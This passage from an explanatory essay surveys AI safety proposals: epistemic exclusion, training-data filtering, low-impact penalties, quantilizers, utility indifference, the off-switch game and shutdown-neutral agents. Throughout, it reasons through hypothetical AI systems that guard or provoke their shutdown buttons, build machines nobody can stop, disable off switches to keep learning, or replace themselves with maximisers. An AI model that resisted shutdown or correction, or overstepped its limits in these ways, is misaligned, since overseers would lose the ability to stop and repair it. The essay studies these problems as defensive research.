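He argued against the strong claim with a story about ten barrels that a person can see into but the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls, and the AI predicts "red". The person finds this mistake ridiculous, but the guess was reasonable given the AI's data. Cases where these two judgments differ are the reason for keeping a person involved.

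Yudkowsky also worried about small errors that add up. Suppose a person would raise a vital objection in one round out of a hundred. "No objection" is then the best guess for every round, and it is right 99% of the time. But if the rounds are independent, a real person has about a 63% chance of objecting at least once in a hundred rounds, while a system that always picks the best guess never produces the objection. Choosing each answer at random according to its predicted probability would fix this simple version. It wouldn't fix his larger concern, which was that the predictions themselves could drift slowly over a million rounds.

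Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano put a number on the accuracy required. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a space shuttle, where one seal at the wrong temperature can destroy the vehicle, and he suspected Christiano didn't share this sense of how small faults combine. Christiano thought their practical disagreements came more from different approaches to research than from different levels of optimism.

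### Limiting what the system can think about

Yudkowsky didn't want to rely on predicting people partly because he was considering genies that would be forbidden to predict them in detail. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI like the one in the upload example. It may model minds only in a few simple, approved ways, but it could still invent nanotechnology. It would be worse at manipulating its programmers, and it would not simulate a person in so much detail that the simulation could suffer. The restriction would also help with User2, since a system that can't model her psychology can't adopt fooling her as a goal, though it could still learn to press the button.

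The restriction is hard to enforce. The designers would need to reliably detect when the system was modelling people or anything people affect, which includes most of the Earth's surface. If people had to approve each new topic, a system that raised one every second would overwhelm them. A commenter objected that nobody would accept such a large loss of ability. He also thought that an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people has a deep flaw, which would show up in some other way.

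In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky described the general form of this idea, which is to keep an AI from modelling some chosen part of reality. He asked how one would build a system that predicts everything in the world except what is in your basement. Facts are connected, so a system that predicts your electricity bill has an incentive to develop the equivalent of a basement model, even if nothing in it is labelled as one. Similarly, to keep a good mathematician from knowing whether 333 is prime, you would have to stop them from adding up the digits, which shows that 9 divides the number, and from multiplying 3 by 111. Yudkowsky noted that an imperfect exclusion might be good enough for real uses.

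One proposed use of limiting what an AI knows is to keep it from thinking about distant superintelligences, which might influence it merely because it reasons about what they would do. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that building an AI that can resist such influence would be more practical.

Designers could also limit how the system changes. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a powerful AI built from algorithms people understand, running on a very large computer cluster while its builders monitor what it is working on. The system does not redesign itself, so what the builders learn about it stays true. They give up any gains from self-improvement, and a less careful rival may overtake them.

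A ban on self-modification may not be enough either. People can't rewire their own brains, but they invented calculators because they wanted to do arithmetic differently from how their brains do it. An AI that would prefer to think differently could likewise build tools outside itself. A critic saw no real distinction between an AI modifying itself and AI tools helping to design the next AI, which was already happening in a modest way. The defender answered that AI-designed algorithms would add capability without helping anyone control it. He cited Eurisko, an early program that improved itself to some extent, while its creator, Douglas Lenat, had to handle all the problems of control.

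### Red cars, blue cars and separate services

All these restrictions assume that designers can separate the abilities they want from the ones they fear. Arbital's *Limited AGI* warns that a general intelligence has no separate modules for thinking about cars and thinking about planes that its makers could set to different strengths. The eighth item of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* makes the stronger claim that the best methods for solving the problems we want solved also solve problems we don't want solved, just as any method for driving red cars also works for blue ones.

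If he is right, a system that can invent a brain scanner can't be made harmless by leaving out the skill of inventing weapons. But being able to invent weapons doesn't mean the system will do so, or that anyone has to give it that task.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that advanced AI would arrive as a growing collection of services, each performing some task, including the task of developing new services. Drexler argued that together they could do anything a general intelligence can do, without there being a single agent with its own plans. His example of a safe and potentially superhuman service is translation. A translator benefits from knowing a great deal about the world, but this knowledge doesn't give it any other task. So Drexler would limit the system's task, its resources and the information it receives, but not its general knowledge.

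This is a better answer to the red and blue cars than trying to build a driver who is blind to blue. But Drexler acknowledged that services reduce the problem of controlling AGI without solving it, and that they could make a dangerous agent easier to build. For a pivotal act, people would also have to combine many services into one long project. Drexler thought people could direct such work by splitting it into separate design tasks. If they handed the combining to an AI because it was faster, they would have something much closer to the agent they were trying to avoid.

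### Removing a subject from the training data

Experiments can now test part of this dispute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce language models that know little about biological weapons. They were concerned about misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Developers add most safeguards after training, and attackers can usually remove them with at most a few hundred steps of further training. The researchers wanted to know whether a model would stay ignorant if it had never read about the subject.

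They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). Another AI had listed telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, which covered about 92% of the main training text. The strictest version removed all the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase of training and kept the harmless ones, which cut the share removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

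The filtered models did poorly on a multiple-choice test of related but harmless biology, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then trained the models on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as other models to which they had added safeguards after training.

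This is evidence that a subject can be cut out with little extra work, which the basement problem had made look doubtful. However, when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information into the prompt, the filtered models could use it. Filtering had removed the facts but left the general skill of reading and applying them, much as one would expect from Yudkowsky's red-car argument. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. None of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied it with documents.

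The models were also small, and the test measured what they knew, not what they could work out. An AI that can invent a brain scanner might be able to rediscover a missing subject from what it knows about neighbouring ones. Biological weapons are also an unusually easy subject to remove, because the relevant documents are few and contain words like "pathogen". A behaviorist genie would have to stay ignorant of human minds, which are a harder subject to remove because people wrote nearly all of the text a language model learns from.

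## Doing the task without side effects and then stopping

Even if the operators convey the task correctly, the system can do far too much. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained why in a 2017 talk, using the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares imagined the broom running a program whose utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The task looks limited, since filling a second cauldron would add no utility.

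But the broom can't be certain that the cauldron is full. There might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. The program chooses the action with the highest expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. If that probability is 99.9% and there are pails left, one more pail may raise it to 99.91%, so the broom keeps pouring. Flooding the floor doesn't lower the score, because Mickey's goal covers only the cauldron.

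The goal leaves out nearly everything Mickey cares about, and the program never treats the job as done. Researchers have tried to fix the omissions with "low impact" (doing the task while changing as little else as possible) and the endless effort with "mild optimisation" (pursuing a goal only until the result is good enough). Taylor et al. (2016) wanted systems that avoid unintended consequences even if their goals don't quite match what the designers meant. Such limits would partly protect operators who had described the task badly.

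### Changing as little else as possible

Nobody can list every bad side effect in advance, and a list would miss anything the system only later became able to affect. Arbital's *low impact* expresses the hope that "big change" is a much simpler idea than "bad change". A system that avoided all unnecessary big changes would also avoid the bad ones, without anyone having to list them.

A big change is hard to define. Counting the things an action affects doesn't work, because every action affects everything. If you twitch your thumb, its gravity very slightly disturbs atoms on the far side of the galaxy. Every plan would get the same maximum penalty, so the penalty wouldn't affect which plan the AI chose. Measuring how far things move also has a problem, because tiny disturbances to the weather grow into large ones. If any action will eventually rearrange the whole atmosphere, causing a hurricane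 on purpose adds nothing to the penalty.

This fault might not show up in testing. A weak system may have a crude model of the world in which most actions affect only a few things, so the penalty works as intended. In a stronger version's more accurate model, every action affects everything, and the penalty stops restraining it. By then the system may be too capable for its operators to shut down.

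Another approach compares the world after the plan with what the world would have been like if the system had done nothing. *Low impact* imagines telling such a system to cure cancer while keeping the difference small. The system might reduce the measured difference by killing enough people to keep the death rate where it was, spreading across the galaxies to hold everything outside human bodies in its expected place, or altering people's brains, as in the pink-car example.

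A penalty can also be too strong. Yudkowsky once objected to a penalty proposed on a whiteboard, a fraction whose denominator could get very close to zero, making the penalty enormous. The system would have spent all its effort on reducing minute probabilities of enormous penalties and never started the task.

### Billions of facts about the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the general form of such a design:

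U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. R has no maximum, but u is meant to have one that is fairly easy to reach, so that no amount of success could outweigh a huge impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline was a world in which the AI was never turned on. To make this a real possibility, they suggested sending the start signal through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. They would then describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. For each combination of values, the AI would estimate its probability with and without the start signal, and R would be the largest difference. Nobody would have to measure the facts. They hoped that an AI couldn't take over the world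 without predictably disturbing some of them.

Using probabilities also helps with chaotic effects. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then swings a close election because he had apricots instead of biscuits. The result matters, but nobody could have predicted it just from knowing the AI was on, so it shouldn't count as high impact.

The operators still have to choose μ. They could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next might make the AI dangerous, with no useful setting in between. There might be no safe setting. News that the AI had done anything could affect economic policy and the future of AI development, so any visible action might count as a large impact.

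### A vase on a conveyor belt

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured impact by what an agent remains able to achieve. They called the method attainable utility preservation. Breaking a vase makes it harder to achieve any goal that involves vases. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers should have given it. The penalty for an action is:

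Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

In this formula, s is the current situation, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at the i-th extra goal from then on. The agent maximises its task reward minus λ times this penalty divided by a scaling factor. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as well as losses, so the penalty applies to acquiring power and escaping shutdown.

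Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds, where an agent could move in four directions or wait. In one, a conveyor belt carried a vase that would be lost when it reached the end. The agent earned 1 point for pushing the vase off the belt. They also recorded a 2-point penalty, hidden from the agent, if it put the vase back on the belt. They generated the extra goals at random, so none of them described what counts as a side effect.

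One version of the agent compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. In that comparison world the vase was lost, so the agent was penalized for as long as the vase stayed safe. The agent therefore rescued the vase, collected its point and put the vase back on the belt. At each step, the preferred version compares acting with waiting from that point on. Once the vase is safe, waiting also leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. This version left the rescued vase alone and achieved the best outcome in all five worlds.

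An ordinary agent with no impact penalty also left the rescued vase alone, so the penalty had created the reason to destroy it. The researchers had built the test to catch this behaviour, and they gave the planning agents perfect models of their tiny worlds. The experiment shows that a better baseline can remove a known perverse incentive, but finding the unknown ones in the real world is much harder.

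*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty for language-model agents. It replaces the extra goals with scores from weaker overseers and adjusts the penalty's strength as bad outcomes occur, which lets operators control the rate of failures over many actions. In a pivotal act, operators would not have a series of survivable failures from which to find the right setting.

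### Plans that can be undone halfway

In Arbital's car-painting list, the abort button has to stop any nanomachines as well as the computer. To make its plan abortable, the AI would build a quiet self-destruct command into every nanomachine, including all copies, so that the half-finished job and the abort command together change very little. It has to arrange this from the start, because the operators may press the button at any moment.

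Abortability would be valuable while the genie in the upload example was building its brain scanner. It would be much harder to provide for "burn all GPUs", because stopping halfway would leave half the chips burnt. Rivals might also still have enough hardware to continue, and they would now know what the operators were trying to do. A pivotal act has to become irreversible at some point, or it wouldn't have the lasting effect that makes it pivotal.

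### Stopping at good enough

A low-impact system may still search as hard as it can for ways to reduce its measured impact, and a hard search is likely to find any flaw in the measure. The goal in Arbital's *Mild optimization* is therefore a system that paints one car pink, keeps the impact fairly low and stops, without trying to make tiny further improvements to the paint job or the impact.

Limiting the score doesn't achieve this, as the cauldron example shows. A more promising rule is satisficing, which accepts any plan that is good enough, for example one with an expected score of at least 0.95. The broom may now stop after a few pails, but the rule doesn't require it to, because a plan with a 99.999999% chance of success also passes.

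A satisficer could also replace itself with a maximiser, a system that always takes the highest-scoring plan. The maximiser would score at least 0.95, so the replacement is acceptable, and it may be easier than doing the work. LessWrong's *Mild Optimization* page lists a 2011 post on this by Stuart Armstrong, "Satisficers want to become maximisers". Arbital compares this to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AGI to do the job, which takes limited effort but produces a system that isn't limited.

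Arbital's *Other-izing* describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer can approve of building another satisficer, but it can also approve of building a maximiser. The same problem affects a system that changes its plan only when it finds a better one, since becoming a maximiser may be better. Satisficing can also be wasteful. A system with a plan that scores 0.98 could add a 3% chance of doing something worthless and still pass a threshold of 0.95.

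A ban on self-modification wouldn't stop the system from building maximising tools outside itself. The system might also pick the top-ranked option at many steps in its own thinking, where a random good one would do. Arbital proposes that any such optimisation should count towards the plan's total, so that a plan doesn't qualify as mild just because the system delegated the hard part.

### Choosing at random from plans that people trust

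Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" is an attempt to limit optimisation without having to identify every harmful plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it with the example of an AI that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would work like this:

1. Start with a distribution of plans that people trust, such as the trades human investors make, with a probability for each.
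2. Rank the plans by how well the AI expects them to do.
3. Keep the best fraction q, for example the best 1%.
4. Draw one of these plans at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, which is 100 times when q is 1%. If plans from the trusted distribution cause harm H on average, the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most H/q, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. This assumes that harm is never negative, so benefits from one plan can't cancel harm from another.

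Setting q to 1 gives plain imitation. As q shrinks, the quantilizer behaves more like a maximiser and the guarantee weakens. *when to use quantilization* recounts Taylor's proof that quantilizing gets the highest expected score for a given limit on how much any action's probability may rise. Quantilizing also gives some protection against building a maximising successor. If trusted people almost never build one, the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as they are to do so.

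Suppose one trusted plan in a million performs a pivotal act, and the AI ranks all such plans at the top. Suppose also that one trusted plan in a billion causes a catastrophe. Those plans may rank high too, so the guarantee has to allow for the case where they all do.

| Fraction of plans kept (q) | Chance of performing the act | Upper limit on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
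| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | Certain | 1 in 1,000 |

To be sure of getting the act, the operators have to accept a limit on harm that is a million times looser. If catastrophic plans made up one in a billion of the trusted distribution, the limit in the last row would be 1 in 1,000, and that risk might be worth taking to end the acute risk period. If they made up one in a million, the limit would be 100%, so it would guarantee nothing. The operators couldn't find out which share was right by trying a billion plans.

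Repeating a more cautious draw doesn't help. With q at 1 in 100, the operators would need about 10,000 draws to expect one success, and the limits on those draws add up to the same 1 in 1,000. Breaking the act into ordinary steps has a similar problem. If the AI chooses from the better half of trusted options at each of twenty steps, it can make a particular sequence 2²⁰ times as likely, again about a million.

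These figures are upper limits, so the real danger could be much smaller. The danger depends on whether harmful plans are common among the few that perform the act. They may be, since technology powerful enough to stop every dangerous AI project could do great damage if the plan went slightly wrong.

### A very large effect from a low-impact system

Pivotal acts also pose a problem for impact limits. Saving humanity from a hostile AI has an enormous effect on the future, so a system that penalises impact has a reason to choose the version of the act that is least likely to work. It might also perform the act and then cancel the benefit. *low impact* gives the example of a system building devices that produce unfriendly AIs at random, to return the danger to its previous level.

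The lack of past examples that is a problem for conservative concepts also limits a quantilizer. If no trusted plan performs the act, no value of q will produce a plan that does. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* leaves open the problem of finding a task that makes great progress and is exceptionally easy to specify, assuming a solution to low impact.

The operators could exempt the intended effects from the penalty. If they want pink cars, they also want people to notice the color. But exempting everything that follows from the task would allow paint made of nanomachines that keep replicating. The system could instead exempt only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. This works for pink cars, which people would notice however the cars were painted. It works less well for shutting down a nuclear plant, where the operators want less radioactivity than usual to escape.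 A pivotal act has no previous examples to show what is usual.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggested a more precise exemption. Suppose an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random process would choose one if the AI were off. If the recommended stock does best, the operators announce it. The penalty compares only worlds in which they make the announcement, so it penalizes the AI for any unusual effects except picking the winner. They called the AI a "probability pump" because it raises the probability of a result that could have happened anyway. The comparison is safe only if success without the AI is not too improbable, which is a serious difficulty for an act that people can't perform themselves.

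They also proposed splitting the act between two AIs. Suppose a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI, Alice, calculates the horizontal aim, and the other, Bob, calculates the vertical aim. Each counts only the impact it would have if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss. Each can therefore give the right answer while having a low impact by its own measure, and the two answers together let the laser deflect the asteroid.

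This fails if the AIs can move around and see that they are both active. It also requires a job that can be split into two harmless answers, and designing a brain scanner probably can't be. The same kind of arrangement can also create a loophole. Armstrong had noticed that if each of two AIs would do the whole job when the other did nothing, each could conclude that its own actions made almost no difference.

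Another option is to raise the allowed impact gradually until the system finds a plan that works. In their grid worlds, Turner and colleagues could seemingly lower λ until the agent became effective, which reduced the risk of starting with too little caution. If this carried over, the first successful plan would have roughly as much impact as the act needs. Armstrong and Levinstein's warning about a sudden jump applies here, and we can't tell from the gridworld results how wide the safe range would be for a far more capable system.

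Perhaps the most practical use of an impact measure is to decide what to ask the operators. The system would list a plan's effects from largest to smallest, and the operators would judge which were acceptable. The measure would have to bring every dangerous effect to their attention, but it wouldn't have to distinguish good effects from bad ones. The system would also need to have no incentive to talk the operators into approving effects.

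The dispute over learning from human judgments, which also arose over the car-painting list, continued in the comments on *low impact*. One commenter argued that if a system can recognise big changes, and 1% of them turn out to be important, it can at least treat every big change as having a 1% chance of being important. The reply was that people can check only a limited number of items. Ten people who each do four detailed checks and forty quick ones a day would check 440 items, so they would miss a catastrophe in 1,000th place on the list. The commenter himself said the main challenge for a learned measure would be to keep working as the system moved from dumb plans to clever ones, some of them optimised to *look* low-impact.

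## Accepting correction and shutdown

Any of the restraints described so far could fail, so the plan relies on the operators being able to stop and repair the system. But a system with a flawed goal has a reason to resist repair. The stamp-collecting AI whose operators wanted bottle caps, for example, would collect fewer stamps if they corrected it. MIRI therefore looked for a design that would accept correction even if its goal was wrong.

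### What a correctable system has to do

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, required four things of such a system:

- It tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
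- It stays correctable as it changes, and any new systems it builds are correctable too.

They thought that failing to produce corrigible agents would be reason enough to give up on a whole approach.

Soares and colleagues rejected an obvious method, penalizing the agent for lying, blocking the shutdown button and so on, because the agent would still gain from misleading people. It would therefore search for ways to mislead them that the definition of "lying" didn't cover. The researchers compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

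"Corrigibility" studies one crude form of correction, a button that turns the agent off. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent has a normal goal, U_N, which may be flawed, and a shutdown goal, U_S, which rewards switching off safely. The problem is to combine the two goals so that the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause a press, builds only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues U_N.

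The ban on causing the shutdown button to be pressed matters because an agent that wants to be switched off and can't reach the button might do something terrible to make the programmers press it.

### Compensating the agent for being switched off

Suppose the agent follows U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. A painting robot expects 10 points for finishing its cars and 2 for shutting down, and there is an even chance of a press, so its expected score is 6. By giving up 1 point's worth of painting, it can guard the button and cut the chance of a press to 10%. That raises its expected score to 8.3, so it guards the button. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 20, shutting down scores higher than painting, and the robot has a reason to provoke them into pressing the button.

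The designers could try to make the two cases worth exactly the same. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced the idea with an AI wired to explosives and a person holding the detonator. A clever AI would try to get control of the detonator, but it would have no reason to bother if it were indifferent to being blown up. In the 2015 version, the combined goal is:

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

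U = U_S + f(a), if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Here a is the agent's first action and E means the expected value. The correction f gives the agent the score it would have expected from carrying on, minus the score it expects from shutting down. For the painting robot, f is 10 − 2 = 8, so being switched off scores 2 + 8 = 10, the same as finishing the cars. Guarding the button would lower its score to 9 in both cases, so it paints. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when it sees that somebody has pressed the button, and that it won't give up even a small amount of U_N to change the chance of a press.

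The second result is also the method's weakness. Suppose the robot writes software for a fleet of paint sprayers, and the extra work of making them respond to the button lowers its score by 0.01 points. If they don't respond to the button, a shutdown will be a disaster, with a U_S score of −1,000.

| | Sprayers obey the button | Sprayers ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 9.99 | 10 |
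| U_S if somebody presses | 2 | −1,000 |
| Compensation f | 7.99 | 1,010 |
| Total if somebody presses | 9.99 | 10 |

The compensation grows to offset the disaster, so the robot saves the 0.01 points and builds sprayers that nobody can stop. For the same reason, it would make no effort to repair a broken button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists preserving the switch as a requirement, but the formula gives the robot no incentive to do so.

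The agent also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues illustrated this with a coin toss that is worth 10 points to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent could first build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press is 10. Under the formula, the agent receives 10 points whether or not the button is pressed, so it builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing damage after any disappointing result, so that people would switch it off.

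Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the sprayers, because the compensation that causes that problem is central to the method. It is also unclear how much effort the agent should put into keeping the button working. If it must put this above everything else, it may use up its resources checking the button repeatedly. They also assumed that somebody could write down U_S, which is hard once a system has begun a large physical project. If the system is halfway through constructing a building, dropping all the heavy machinery at once could kill people, and taking the building down safely would require the system to stay on for days.

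### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tries to give a robot a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. The human knows whether the action is good and permits it only if it is.

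Suppose the robot gives an action a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20.

| What the robot does | If the action is good (60%) | If it is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is fairly confident. For example, if a good outcome is worth 10, a bad one -20 and a blocked action 0, a robot that gives the good outcome a 99% chance can expect 9.7 from acting and 9.9 from deferring.

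The margin is then so small that human error can eliminate it. If the human chooses wrongly one time in ten, deferring is still worth 4.6 in the original case and remains the best option. But for the robot that is 99% sure, deferring is worth only about 8.9, so it does better by acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a gentler model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, and found the same trade-off. Their example was a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

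Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible about what people want, because it then couldn't choose anything useful to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot gets more options, and a machine designing a brain scanner would have a great many.

### Once the robot has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that if the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself. MIRI developed this into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference.

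Suppose the robot could find out whether the action is good by watching people for a month. It would then act only if the action was good, for an average payoff of 6, the same as deferring to a perfect human. If the human errs one time in ten, deferring is worth only 4.6, so the robot should disable the switch and finish its observations. A robot that expects to learn enough later therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off now.

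This would be harmless if the robot were sure to learn the right thing, since nobody would then need the switch. But its designers have to tell it what counts as evidence about people's wishes, and they may get that wrong. Soares and colleagues imagined an AI that maximises people's internal satisfaction but isn't sure what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would probably resist if people tried to switch it off to stop it drugging them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a similar example, in which an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and can learn it from people, but nothing in its framework lets it learn that they don't want the paperclips.

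It doesn't help to make the robot believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about what is good, because it then has no reason to defer to humans either. The behaviorist genie, which isn't allowed to model people in detail, has a similar problem. It couldn't easily work out its operators' values without their knowledge, but it also couldn't follow the argument for trusting their judgment.

The objection is strongest against a sovereign that has centuries to learn. A task AGI might finish its job while it still had plenty to learn from its operators, in which case its incentive to defer would last until the job was done. However, the designers would have to know how fast it learns, and the incentive would still depend on whether they had correctly defined what it should count as evidence.

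### MIRI's failed search for a formula

In item 23 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow its own shutdown without trying to cause it. He thought accepting correction is unnatural for any reasoning that chooses actions for their consequences. He added that many lines of reasoning against shutdown may appear only at high levels of intelligence.

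A small group of people searched for a formula and didn't find one, which doesn't prove that none exists. The 2015 theorems cover only particular ways of combining two utility functions, and Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might require giving up utility maximisation altogether. A system also doesn't need a formula to behave well. People stop what they are doing when asked, even though nobody has written an equation for that behaviour.

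Still, the group worked on the simplest possible case, with one button and three moments in time, and couldn't meet five modest requirements at once. A formula would also have given the operators an argument that the system will accept shutdown in a situation new to both them and it, which a record of good behaviour can't provide. Without such an argument, they have to rely on the system's trained obedience carrying over from practice jobs to the pivotal act.

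### Agents with no preference about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley formalized MIRI's difficulty as a theorem, then looked for a way around it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists the theorem's six assumptions. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer, and its preferences are transitive. It prefers a higher chance of a better result, and is indifferent to shifts in probability between results it ranks equally. It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards. It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the shutdown button, only about what happens afterwards. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects from staying on to what it expects from being switched off, and will reliably cause a press if it has the opposite preference.

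Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from Thornley's theorem. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop, and a request can change that. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found than leave it, but drops it when told to. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and an agent that respects people's wishes would also care about not defying one. Thorstad accepts that this would not move an agent unconcerned with human preferences. But MIRI wanted shutdown to work for that kind of agent, because shutdown was meant to protect people if they had given the agent the wrong goal. So Thorstad's objection weakens the theorem as evidence that disaster is likely, but it doesn't provide the safety mechanism that the plan needs.

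Thornley's proposed solution is to train agents that have *no preference* between lives of different lengths. This differs from being indifferent. If you are indifferent between two holidays, adding a free breakfast to one will make you prefer it. But if you can't rank a career in law against a career in music, a slightly higher salary in law probably won't make you prefer law. Utility indifference has to keep two numbers exactly equal as circumstances change, whereas a missing preference can survive small changes to either option.

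He calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is the course of events up to shutdown. Suppose an agent expects to collect 3 coins in a short life and 10 in a long one, with an even chance of each. It can pay 1 coin to make the long life 99% likely. An ordinary agent pays, because this raises its average from 6.5 coins to about 8.9. A POST agent only compares lives of the same length. Paying would leave it with 2 coins instead of 3 in the short life and 9 instead of 10 in the long one, so it keeps its coin and leaves the odds of an early shutdown unchanged.

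Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proved that POST, together with other conditions, implies a property he calls Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. The proof shows how an agent with the right preferences would behave, but it doesn't show that training will produce those preferences.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the training in 2026, in small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. According to Thorstad, they changed the reward so that agents learned to vary at random how long they ran before shutdown, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in the time each run lasted.

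Thorstad objects that being neutral about lifespan makes agents worse at their jobs. In one of his examples, an agent's life lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button, and it can reach both coins only in the longer life. An ordinary agent presses the button and takes both. The neutral agent does so only about half the time, and would do so no more often if the longer life offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues were aware of this, and their measure of usefulness compares an agent only with the best it could have done in a life of the same length.

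This drawback would be partly acceptable in a task AGI, since its operators want to be able to stop it before it finishes. But a pivotal act may have opponents. A neutral agent would have no preference between completing the act and being cut off early by a rival who attacks its computers, so people would have to defend those computers.

Another objection is that gaps in an agent's preferences may not last. John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, treat an agent with incomplete preferences as something like a committee. Suppose one member cares about coins in short lives, another cares about coins in long ones, and each can veto any change. Both may do better by agreeing in advance to accept some losses in return for larger gains elsewhere. The committee then behaves as if it had a complete ranking, and it may again be willing to give something up for a longer life. *Invulnerable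 Incomplete Preferences* replies with theorems meant to show that an agent can keep its gaps without ever choosing a strategy that is strictly worse than another available to it. If that is right, a sensible agent need not fill the gaps, though it might still do so for another reason, such as training that rewarded finishing long jobs.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds incomplete preferences to a game like Hadfield-Menell's. The robot serves human preferences, and every act carries a separate instruction about whether to shut down. One requirement is that the ranking of tasks and the ranking of shutdown instructions must not depend on each other, so that wanting a task done can't become a reason to block shutdown.

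### Correction as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks the earlier proposals went wrong by giving the system any goal besides accepting correction. If an AI also wants pink cars, it will keep having reasons to avoid correction that would interfere with getting them. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposed building AI models whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them. Such an AI would paint cars only because its operators had asked it to.

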